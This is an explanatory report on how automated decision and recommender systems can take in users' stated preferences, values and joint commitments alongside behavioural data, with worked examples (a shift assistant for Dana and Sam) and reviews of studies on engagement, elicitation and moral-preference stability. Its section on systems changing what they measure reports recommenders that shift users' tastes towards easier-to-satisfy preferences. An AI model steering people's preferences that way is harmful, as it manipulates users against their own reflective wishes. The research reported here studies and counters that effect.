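# Building Users' Stated Values and Relationships into Automated Decision Systems

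## What people say, what they do, and what the system is given

An automated decision system is software that ranks, recommends, allocates or acts for people, with or without a human approving each decision. Examples include social media feeds and programs that score job applications for recruiters. Most such systems rely on behavioural learning, in which developers fit a model to recorded actions, such as clicks, purchases or past choices, and treat those actions as evidence of what people want. People can also state what they want, but a designer who hopes to use their statements has to decide where to put them in the system and what to do when what people say conflicts with what they do.

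Governments define these systems more narrowly. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* for state agencies gives the state's legal definition: a computational process that issues a simplified output (such as a score or recommendation), assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. This excludes spam filters and calculators. Canada's federal rules cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI, even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They exclude a program that only applies an age limit fixed by regulation, because that takes no judgement. Agencies sometimes misjudge what counts. The California Department of Technology's *High Risk ADS Report for Program Year 2025* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use, and six other agencies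 reported systems but then decided that theirs did not meet the definition.

Much the same design problem arises in recommender systems, the programs that select and order content on services such as Netflix and Instagram. A good deal of the research on the problem concerns these systems.

### Five places where a statement can enter

A person's statements can enter a decision system through its objective, features, training labels, limits on action, or the controls it offers while running.

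The objective is the quantity the software is built to maximize. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that software can pursue a value only after a team turns it into a metric, and that most metrics are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what people care about. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning the things users do in normal use of a platform that its operators think go along with value to someone. Users can also help choose the objective. In one project that Stray and colleagues describe, representatives of the people affected worked out the ranking function for a service that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks.

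Features are the facts a model receives about a person or an item when it makes a prediction. They can include a user's declared interests as well as their click history. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) gives the example of Buzzr, a news recommender. Its researchers got more useful recommendations by considering the feeds a user had subscribed to than by drawing on a broader pool.

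Training labels are the answers a model learns to reproduce, so a model whose labels record clicks learns to predict clicks. Labels can also come from surveys. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks them how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. Only a tiny fraction of users see such a survey, so companies commonly train a model to predict from behaviour how everyone else would have answered, and those predictions affect their feeds. Stray and colleagues consider the method promising but warn that the predictions are proxies that need constant checking against real answers.

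A limit on action rules out an option no matter how highly the system scores it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe a notification service for people who work together, in which one member's wish for privacy overrides the wish of any number of colleagues to know what that member is doing. Product teams also set numeric limits, such as the largest drop in the diversity of recommended news that any later change may cause, though these apply more to the engineers' changes than to any single recommendation.

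Controls let people state preferences while they use the system. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users add or remove interests that shape what they see in Feed, Reels and Explore (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*). When the feature reached the main feed in June 2026, users still could not ask it for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month Instagram tested more controls, which, according to Hutchinson (2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*), still left out some of users' biggest requests. Meta nonetheless brought the feature to Facebook in October (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). A control's designer decides which preferences users can express with it. Users are also poor judges of whether a control works.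 Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls could raise satisfaction without improving anything, and other research in which people failed to notice large effects of controls that did work.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, somebody who would rather have tea than coffee this morning has a preference.

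A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose. On the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for her if she chose X from some set of options that also contained Y. Writing C(B) for what she chooses from a set B:

X ≽ Y if and only if, for some B, X ∈ C(B) and Y ∈ B.

The inference is useful only if her choices are consistent. Economists test this with the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both. Sensible people break this rule. In the encyclopedia's example, a host offers Erna the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her taste in fruit is the same in both cases, but a model given only the options and her choice cannot represent the politeness that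 changed her decision.

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Surveys commonly ask whether respondents would vote for a proposed change at a given cost, or which they prefer of two or more alternatives that differ in several attributes (Johnston, 2017). A designer can treat the answer as more behaviour, to be used alongside clicks, since speaking and ticking boxes are things people do. Or the designer can treat it as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, which may cover things that clicks never reveal. For example, a survey can ask which lottery prize a person would most like to win, a preference that no choice could reveal. How well statements and choices agree can depend on the measure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that people's stated priorities matched their ratings of AI responses under one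 way of scoring the responses but not under another.

A reflective preference is one that a person holds after considering their goals and values. Philosophers have a more demanding ideal, the preferences someone would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Those are hard to work out, so designers just give people some time and some good questions. The dialogue system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is based on the view that people in a new situation seldom have preferences already, and form them by reflecting. If so, a good interview partly creates the preferences it records.

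When people reflect, they often find that they have preferences about their own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls these meta-preferences. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Similarly, someone may enjoy a film and wish that she didn't. Her viewing history would show that she watched the film, but not that she had this wish.

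### Values, goals and joint commitments

A value is something a person treats as a reason across many choices. Someone who values honesty returns extra change at a shop and admits mistakes at work. Friedman and colleagues use the word more loosely, for "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples range from friendship to morning tea, though morning tea is usually only a preference in the narrower sense.

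A goal is an outcome a person is trying to bring about, such as running ten kilometres by the spring. She can complete a goal, unlike a value such as honesty.

A joint commitment is one that two or more people make together, such as two neighbours agreeing to share the school run on Fridays. On the standard account, neither neighbour can cancel the arrangement alone, even if one comes to prefer a lie-in, though philosophers disagree about why. A system that acts for one neighbour is therefore handling a commitment that partly belongs to the other, who may never have used the software.

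People make choices out of concern for other people, justice and tradition, as well as for their own advantage. Any of these motives can lead to the same choice, and a log of choices doesn't record which ones did.

### From revealed preference to value sensitive design

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone. Economists had largely given up measuring pleasure, but they still wrote about a buyer's indifference between goods as if they could observe it. Samuelson objected that if introspection cannot establish how utility behaves, many will doubt that it can establish indifference either. He wanted to start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Most economists did not go that far, and he may have changed his mind later, but economists still derive preference orderings from observed choices and check whether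 the choices are consistent.

Other researchers kept asking questions. Fowkes (1998), in *The Development of Stated Preference Techniques in Transport Planning*, traces the practice back to 1931, when L. L. Thurstone had people choose between combinations of coats, hats and shoes. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman replied in 1942 that people cannot know how they would really choose, and will tidy their answers into something plausible and spurious. A study of 1951 tried to meet the objection with breakfasts of bacon and egg, obliging people to eat whatever they had chosen. In 1964 the theory of conjoint measurement supplied a way of analysing such answers: treat each option as a weighted combination of its attributes. Market researchers took this up in the 1970s, and transport planners followed. In a British study of 1981, respondents ranked nine train services that differed in frequency,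 journey time and fare. The analysts then looked for numbers that would reproduce each ranking when added up:

score = w(frequency) + w(journey time) + w(fare).

A number like this, which measures how much one consideration counts against the others, is called a weight. Surveys are hardest to replace where there is no behaviour to observe. Bradley and Kroes, in *Forecasting issues in stated preference survey research*, give the example of a new route such as the Channel Tunnel.

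Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design, a method for bringing people's values into software design. It combines conceptual work (who is affected, and which values are at stake), empirical work (how those people understand and rank the values, and whether they act as they say) and technical work (what a given technology makes easy or hard). In one project, the team worked out what informed consent would require for cookies, the small files that websites store through a browser, and found that in 1999 browsers still accepted every cookie by default. They then altered the Mozilla browser so that users could see each cookie arrive and deal with it immediately. Testing led them to add minimal distraction as a requirement, because people who face too many requests for consent begin to answer without thinking.

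### Ekstrand and Willemsen's complaint

Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that by 2016 recommender systems had become behaviourist. Developers favoured clicks over ratings, and judged new designs by A/B tests, which compare what different groups of users do, rather than by surveys. When what users said conflicted with what they did, developers ignored what they said. Ekstrand and Willemsen acknowledge that behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour well. They quote a practitioner with experience at Netflix who found it better than explicit ratings "almost always", but they focus on the cases where it is not.

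Their case is partly moral. They argue that a metric such as sales or click-through rate contains a judgement about what a good recommendation is, and that users who cannot respond to it can only accept or reject the result. They wonder whether Twitter's users would have accepted its move away from a chronological timeline more readily if those users had felt heard. The practical part starts from a remark by Neil Hunt of Netflix that the company's key metric, people watching films, cannot distinguish between users who benefit from the service and users who are addicted to it.

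A user who says one thing and does another may not understand her own desires, in which case a recommender does well to ignore what she says. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on her past will reinforce what she wants to stop. Her click history is consistent with either explanation. Ekstrand and Willemsen think the danger of reinforcing old behaviour is greatest when a recommender is meant to help people change, as with eating better or using less energy. They describe an energy-saving recommender that orders measures by difficulty, with turning off the lights much easier than buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests steps that match a person's ability.

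The paper recommends that developers listen to users when designing the application, choosing the algorithm, collecting its input and evaluating the result. Its evidence that listening helps is thin, consisting of Buzzr and a few promising designs, and it offers no test for telling confused users from dissatisfied ones. It makes a much stronger case that behaviour alone cannot show what users value.

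### Dana and Sam

Suppose an assistant answers requests for evening work shifts on behalf of Dana. She accepted 8 of the last 10. She says time with her partner, Sam, matters most to her, and she has agreed with Sam to keep Tuesday evenings free.

A model given only the count would estimate an 8 in 10 chance that Dana accepts the next shift, whether or not it falls on a Tuesday. Her acceptances are evidence of a revealed preference for taking the shifts. What she says about Sam expresses a value, and Tuesday evenings are a joint commitment with Sam. Either of Ekstrand and Willemsen's readings could be right. Dana may care about evenings at home less than she says, or she may be working more of them than she would like. The assistant's designer also has to decide how to use what she says. Time with Sam could count in the objective, or the assistant could ask her after each shift whether she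 was glad she took it and use her answer as a label for that shift. The Tuesday agreement could be a feature in the model, a limit that no shift can override, or a setting that Dana switches on and off herself.

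## When behaviour is a good guide and when it misleads

Before asking Dana anything, the designer of her shift assistant has to decide whether her record of accepted shifts is a good enough guide to what she wants. People produce behavioural data just by using a service, so it is plentiful and takes them no extra effort. Satisfaction surveys yield orders of magnitude less data, according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Choices also have real stakes. Someone who watches a two-hour film gives up two hours, but she can praise a documentary in a survey without giving up anything.

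Behaviour also predicts further behaviour well, as Ekstrand and Willemsen acknowledged. According to Franklin, Ashton and colleagues in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), this is why developers have widely dropped users' ratings from recommender systems. Behavioural data is enough for forecasting how many people will stream a match on Friday. To serve those people, the designer also has to assume that what they do is what they want. That assumption is safe for somebody who buys the same printer paper every month, but less safe for somebody who is still scrolling at one in the morning.

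### Longer use with less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or she may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without much worry.

Their model splits a user into two parts. System 2 looks ahead, and its judgement counts as what she really wants. System 1 reacts on impulse to whatever she has just seen. As she works through a stream of posts or videos, four quantities matter:

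- Value (v̄) is the average benefit she gets from an item while she still wants more.
- The outside option (W) is what she would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item pulls her on to the next one, whether or not she wants it.

A visit has two phases. While she still wants more, she gains v̄ − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she gets nothing from the content, but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

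expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose v̄ is 3 and W is 1, and the platform tries several kinds of content.

| Content | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
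| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third rows both double her viewing, but one doubles her benefit and the other halves it. An A/B test that measured only session length would rate them equally. If the platform made its content any more moreish than in the last row, she would stop visiting. A team that raised moreishness in small steps would therefore see use climb to 15 items and then drop to zero, much like the heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

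Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so greed does not explain the result. Impulse does not explain every case either. For example, someone may spend longer watching a long series of instructional videos than a single short one that would have taught her the same thing.

They also prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness never exceeds α, and value always stays within β of some figure v₀, then choosing content by engagement costs the user at most

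2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the number of items she would watch if the platform chose what was best for her. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a benefit of roughly 10. Salad is safe to refill, in other words, but the host has to know that it is salad.

The model is theoretical, so it shows what can happen, not how often. It also treats system 2 as the real person, which is a value judgement. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. They cite a formal proof that an observer cannot infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from behaviour alone. The guest who finishes the chips could be a rational lover of chips or an irrational dieter, and an observer must assume something about what is good for her to choose between these explanations.

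### What tempts and what enriches

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built on this model but asked which item a person picks, where Kleinberg and colleagues asked how long she stays. Their version suits Netflix or YouTube better than a feed of short posts, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. Each item has some enrichment, u, which is the benefit the user really wants, and some temptation, v, which is its immediate pull. She picks whatever has the highest choice score:

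choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ is the weight she gives to enrichment. When she rates an item afterwards, the same formula applies with a higher λ, because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

In one of the paper's examples, a user's alternative to the platform is online gambling. The figures below are illustrative, with λ set to 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
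|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Gambling, off the platform | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If the platform goes by ratings, it recommends the lecture, and she gambles instead. If it goes by clicks, it recommends cat videos, and she gains 1. It does best by recommending only the science show, from which she gains 5. Adding the cat videos would reduce her gain to 1, so in this model an extra option can do harm. If her alternative is revising for an exam rather than gambling, the platform may serve her best by recommending something dull enough that she revises instead.

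In a simulation of 1,000 users and 250 items, Anwar and colleagues' method beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone and by temptation alone. Ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings when users' alternatives were tempting and poor, so a designer who discards behaviour and relies on statements can make things worse. The team then used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site. The data contains 32 million ratings but does not record what users had to choose from, so the team simulated the choices and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. In both tests, the method won under conditions that matched its own assumptions. No real users tried the recommender in these tests, and a platform adopting it would have to find out how good its users' alternatives are.

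### The options people had

One of those three researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there were fewer other things to do.

Behaviour reveals preferences only among the options that people have and notice. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, contrast people's actual choices with those they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Some values match none of the available options. For example, a person may want public debate to support democracy, but no button on her feed lets her choose that.

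The way a service displays its options also affects what people choose. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an article from a list of ten. The researchers randomly assigned each article's position and the number of likes beside it. Position, likes and the reader's own stance on the topic all affected what people clicked, so a click on the top article partly reflects how the list was presented.

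People may also not yet know what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models people who discover their preferences by consuming things. If they always consume two things together, such as coffee and cake, they cannot tell which one they enjoy, and neither can anyone studying their purchases. In the model, people learn most when they try one good at a time, which a feed of similar recommendations rarely allows.

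### When the system changes what it measures

Developers commonly retrain a recommender on clicks its own recommendations produced. If its predictions improve, it may have learned more about its users, or the users may have changed to fit it. Ashton and Franklin point out that it is hard to know which.

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. Software that maximizes engagement over a long period can therefore score better by moving users towards those tastes, even if nobody intended it to. In simulations for *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that a recommender optimized for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. One that looked only a step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. They then estimated how tastes would drift if recommendations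 were random, and penalized a recommender for departing from that drift. The penalized version still kept users engaged without manipulating them. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted change happens in practice.

Ashton and Franklin object that random drift is the wrong standard, because people welcome some changes. A listener may be delighted that a music service gave her a taste for jazz. They would have the system ask users, for instance by telling a user that it has inferred she likes 1970s musicals and letting her say whether that is right.

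But her answers can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system showed him some, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He would value the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen would reach a positive total by the third exposure, so it would convert him. Going by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

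The researchers compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Every rule either encouraged influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. Relying on what people say does not avoid the problem, because their statements can also conflict. In another of the researchers' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some.

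One user's clicks also affect what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments and simulations with lists of controversial news, including lists that moved articles up or down according to users' activity. It reports that rewarding engagement and personalizing the lists made extremism and polarization worse. Later readers choose from a list that earlier readers' reactions have shaped, and their own clicks change the ranking again.

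### The Twitter audit

The best evidence from a working platform is Milli, Carroll and colleagues' *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Without the tweets from followed accounts for comparison, an angry feed might only mean that the user had chosen to follow angry people.

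Engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people thought somewhat worse of those opponents and felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier.

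Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. When Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those from the accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted from the feed as a whole, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

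The team also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than one ranked by engagement. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook, where the groups were racial or religious, had found that using stated preferences reduced favouritism towards one's own group. The researchers then tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views, but it added an aim that participants had not expressed in their ratings.

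The audit has limits. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at feeds at only one point in time. Twitter had selected about half of the tweets available for re-ranking because it predicted engagement with them, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other political side that participants would have wanted. Nobody used the alternative feed, so the study cannot show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

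### Young adults who noticed a gap

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looks more closely at how people explain the difference between what they want and what they click. Americans aged 18 to 24 had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they had not engaged with them any more than with low-quality ones.

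The researchers then interviewed 20 people who showed a gap and turned away four who did not. The interviews therefore cannot show how common the gap is. The threshold for having a gap was also low. Participants qualified if they engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of content one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25.

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. Most favoured accuracy and a balance of views. Their feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were, and most participants found their own more satisfying than the engagement-ranked one. One participant said that after they once liked a conspiracy post, they received a flood of them. Unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit, the participants' feeds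 were politically mixed. That may be because the researchers supplied a balanced set of posts, or because people choose more balanced feeds for others than for themselves.

Four of the 20 participants built feeds that looked like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but picked attention-grabbing posts because they did not know which outlets were reliable, so people can sincerely state a value without being able to recognize what satisfies it.

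### Are statements just for show?

A sceptic might say that people only state the preferences that make them look good. If someone tells a researcher that she wants fact-checks and then opens the gossip, perhaps her answer was only polite.

Two studies give this view some support. Kim and colleagues' participants, talking to an interviewer on Zoom, asked for balance, while Milli and colleagues' participants, filling in an online survey about individual tweets, preferred to see less of the other side. A sceptic would predict this pattern, although the studies differ in many ways.

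The survey answers are also evidence against the idea that people state preferences only to look good. People trying to look good would have asked for fewer attacks on their opponents, but the respondents didn't. Kim and colleagues also took precautions against such answers. They never labelled a post as divisive or low-quality, and they gave each participant only ten coins, so backing one post left less for the others. Social pressure affects behaviour too, since the displayed number of likes influences what people click.

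In any case, statements can be useful without being pure. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a rating mixes enrichment and temptation just as a choice does, but in different proportions. Take the technical lecture from the earlier example, with a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5:

0.25u + 0.75v = 3.5

0.75u + 0.25v = 6.5

These equations have one solution, u = 8 and v = 2, and the analyst needs both the behaviour and the statement to find it. In practice the analyst would also have to estimate the weights. The model leaves out any wish to impress, which is a good reason to ask questions that make it hard to show off.

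### A short test

If the task is only to forecast what people will do, behaviour is enough. If the aim is to serve them, a designer can rely on behaviour alone when the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. **Did people have good alternatives, and notice them?** If not, the record mostly describes what was on offer.
2. **Do people who use the service more say that they benefit more?** A small survey can check this even if it is too small to train a model. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if reported benefit falls off in the longest sessions, impulse may be outlasting interest. The designer can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they did.
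3. **Would people want much the same things if the system had not influenced them?** Giving a small group random recommendations for a while provides a rough comparison.
4. **Does the choice affect only the person making it, and can the available actions express what matters to her?** If not, somebody has to ask her, and perhaps other people as well.

Dana's record fails the first and last questions. Every request in it was for evening work, so it cannot show whether she would rather work mornings. Sam, who has a stake in Tuesday evenings, does not appear in it.

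## Asking people for their values and goals

Dana's record of accepted shifts cannot show how much pay would make up for a missed evening with Sam, so the designer of her shift assistant has to ask her. Elicitation is researchers' term for any procedure that gets people to express their values or preferences in a usable form. The quickest procedures take a minute or two and produce a few numbers, while an interview takes longer and can produce a page of detailed instructions.

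### The three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls the whole job value inference and divides it into three steps. Identification finds which values matter in a particular setting, estimation works out how each person ranks those values, and aggregation combines these rankings into one for the group. Dana's assistant acts for one person, so its designer needs only identification and estimation.

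Liscio and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to learn people's values by running software over their records alone, because people are often unaware of their own values and their actions don't show them clearly. Priorities also change with the setting. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may put safety first in a pandemic. The researchers would have software make a first estimate from people's actions and the reasons they give for them, then help people examine and correct it.

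In the paper's imaginary example, a government consults the public online about COVID-19 rules, and software estimates that the values of one participant, Amber, are very different from the group's. Amber may care about something that is missing from the list of values, the software may have misread her votes, or she may not accept that she differs from everyone else. To find out, the software asks her why she voted for a particular proposal. The paper reports no experiment.

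Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried something close to the fully automatic approach. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a standard values questionnaire. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Some participants complained that it gave too much weight to whatever they happened to mention. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A user's approval of such a profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile is accurate.

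### Value questionnaires

The questionnaire in that study is one of four that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz has developed to measure ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, arranges the values in a circle. A person can often serve two neighbouring values with the same action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, achievement is opposite benevolence, and someone who works late to get ahead may have less time to look after her family.

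In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth". They first pick the most and least important values on a list and then rate the rest against those two. The other three questionnaires describe people, with items such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents mark how much each person is like them. Respondents just have to recognize themselves in these descriptions, whereas rating abstract words works only if they have already put their values into words.

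| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes for most people | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 |

Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 the more a person's answers to questions about the same value agree. The 21-item version has only about two questions per value, so one careless answer can change a score a lot. The PVQ-RR has as many items as the Schwartz Value Survey but takes less time, and it can also distinguish 19 narrower values.

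*Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* notes that the Polish version of the PVQ-RR has no total score. Analysts usually want to know which values a person puts ahead of others. Because some people rate everything highly, an analyst can subtract each person's average rating from their score for each value and compare the results.

A questionnaire is an easy way for Dana's designer to learn which values to ask about next. It would not show how much pay makes up for a lost evening, because Schwartz designed the items to apply across all situations. Researchers can reword the instructions to ask about work or family life, but the items stay general. Liscio and colleagues add that people asked directly about their values often give incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match their behavior.

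### Ratings and swing weights

With direct rating, Dana gives each consideration a number from 0 to 100 for its importance. Suppose she gives time with Sam 90, and income and rest 80 each. Dividing by the total of 250 turns these into weights of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The exercise takes her about a minute, but she can rate everything as important without giving anything up, and she isn't told how much income or how many evenings are at stake.

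Decision analysts use a method called swing weighting to deal with this. The designer asks Dana to imagine a bad week, with one free evening with Sam, no extra pay and five hours' sleep a night. The designer then asks which one of these she would raise to the best level she could realistically expect. She picks time with Sam, and that swing from worst to best gets 100 points. She scores the other swings against it, giving 60 to income and 40 to rest. Each swing's weight is its points divided by the total of 200.

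| Consideration | Worst week | Best week | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with Sam | 1 evening | 5 evenings | 100 | 0.5 |
| Income | $0 extra | $240 extra | 60 | 0.3 |
| Rest | 5 hours a night | 8 hours a night | 40 | 0.2 |

The designer can now check the weights by showing Dana the trade-off they imply. Four more evenings with Sam are worth 0.5, so each is worth 0.125 if they all count equally. Each extra dollar is worth 0.3 ÷ 240, or 0.00125, so one evening is worth $100 of extra pay. Dana may well object that this is far too low, or that the first evening in a week matters much more than the fifth, and either reply would improve the model. If a typical evening shift pays $60, her weights also imply that she should turn most shifts down, but she accepted 8 of the last 10.

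The weights depend on the ranges. If the most she could earn were $120, the swing in income would be worth only 30 points to her. The weights would become roughly 0.59 for Sam, 0.18 for income and 0.24 for rest, even though she would care about money as much as before. A designer who saves the weights without the ranges won't be able to interpret them.

Swing weighting takes longer than direct rating, and people can find it hard to imagine the bad week. The result might also surprise Dana, because at $100 an evening, a well-paid shift on a Tuesday would outweigh the evening she has promised to Sam.

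### Choosing between two options

Many people find it easier to choose than to assign numbers. In a pairwise comparison, Dana sees two possible weeks and picks the one she would rather have. After enough of these choices, an analyst can estimate her weights with the Bradley-Terry model:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

P(A) is the probability that she chooses option A, and a₁ and b₁ are the amounts of the first feature, such as free evenings, in each option. Each β is a weight, and the analyst looks for the values of β that best fit her choices.

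Suppose her weights are 1 per evening and 0.01 per dollar, which again makes an evening worth $100. Week A has three evenings with Sam and $120 in extra pay, and week B has four evenings and $60. The right-hand side is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so she should choose week A about 40% of the time. The value of an evening in dollars depends only on the ratio between the weights, so doubling both would leave it at $100. But larger weights mean more consistent choices, so she would then choose week A only 31% of the time.

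Each choice carries little information, so the method needs many of them. It also assumes that people add up weighted considerations, which may poorly describe how they reason about moral questions.

### The same question for two weeks

Most researchers who use this method ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answer on another day. Each question described two patients who needed a kidney, and participants chose which one should get the only kidney available.

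The researchers ran two studies and analysed the answers of 19 people in the first and 52 in the second. In the first, the patients differed in how much longer they would live with the kidney, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study replaced most of these with details such as time on the waiting list and obesity. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions in each. Six of the questions came up in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

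Participants gave their usual answer to the easy questions at least 99% of the time. They were less consistent on controversial questions, defined as those where fewer than three-quarters of all answers favoured the same patient. In one, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years and a patient who would gain 20 and had waited three. According to the paper's summary, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions around 10 to 18% of the time, while the range for the four questions that met this definition was 10 to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered all six repeated questions the same way every time.

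People changed their answers more often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, because a small difference in score means a probability close to 50%. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer on the question above when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). They were not pressing the wrong button either, since the second study let them go back after each choice and they did so less than 2% of the time.

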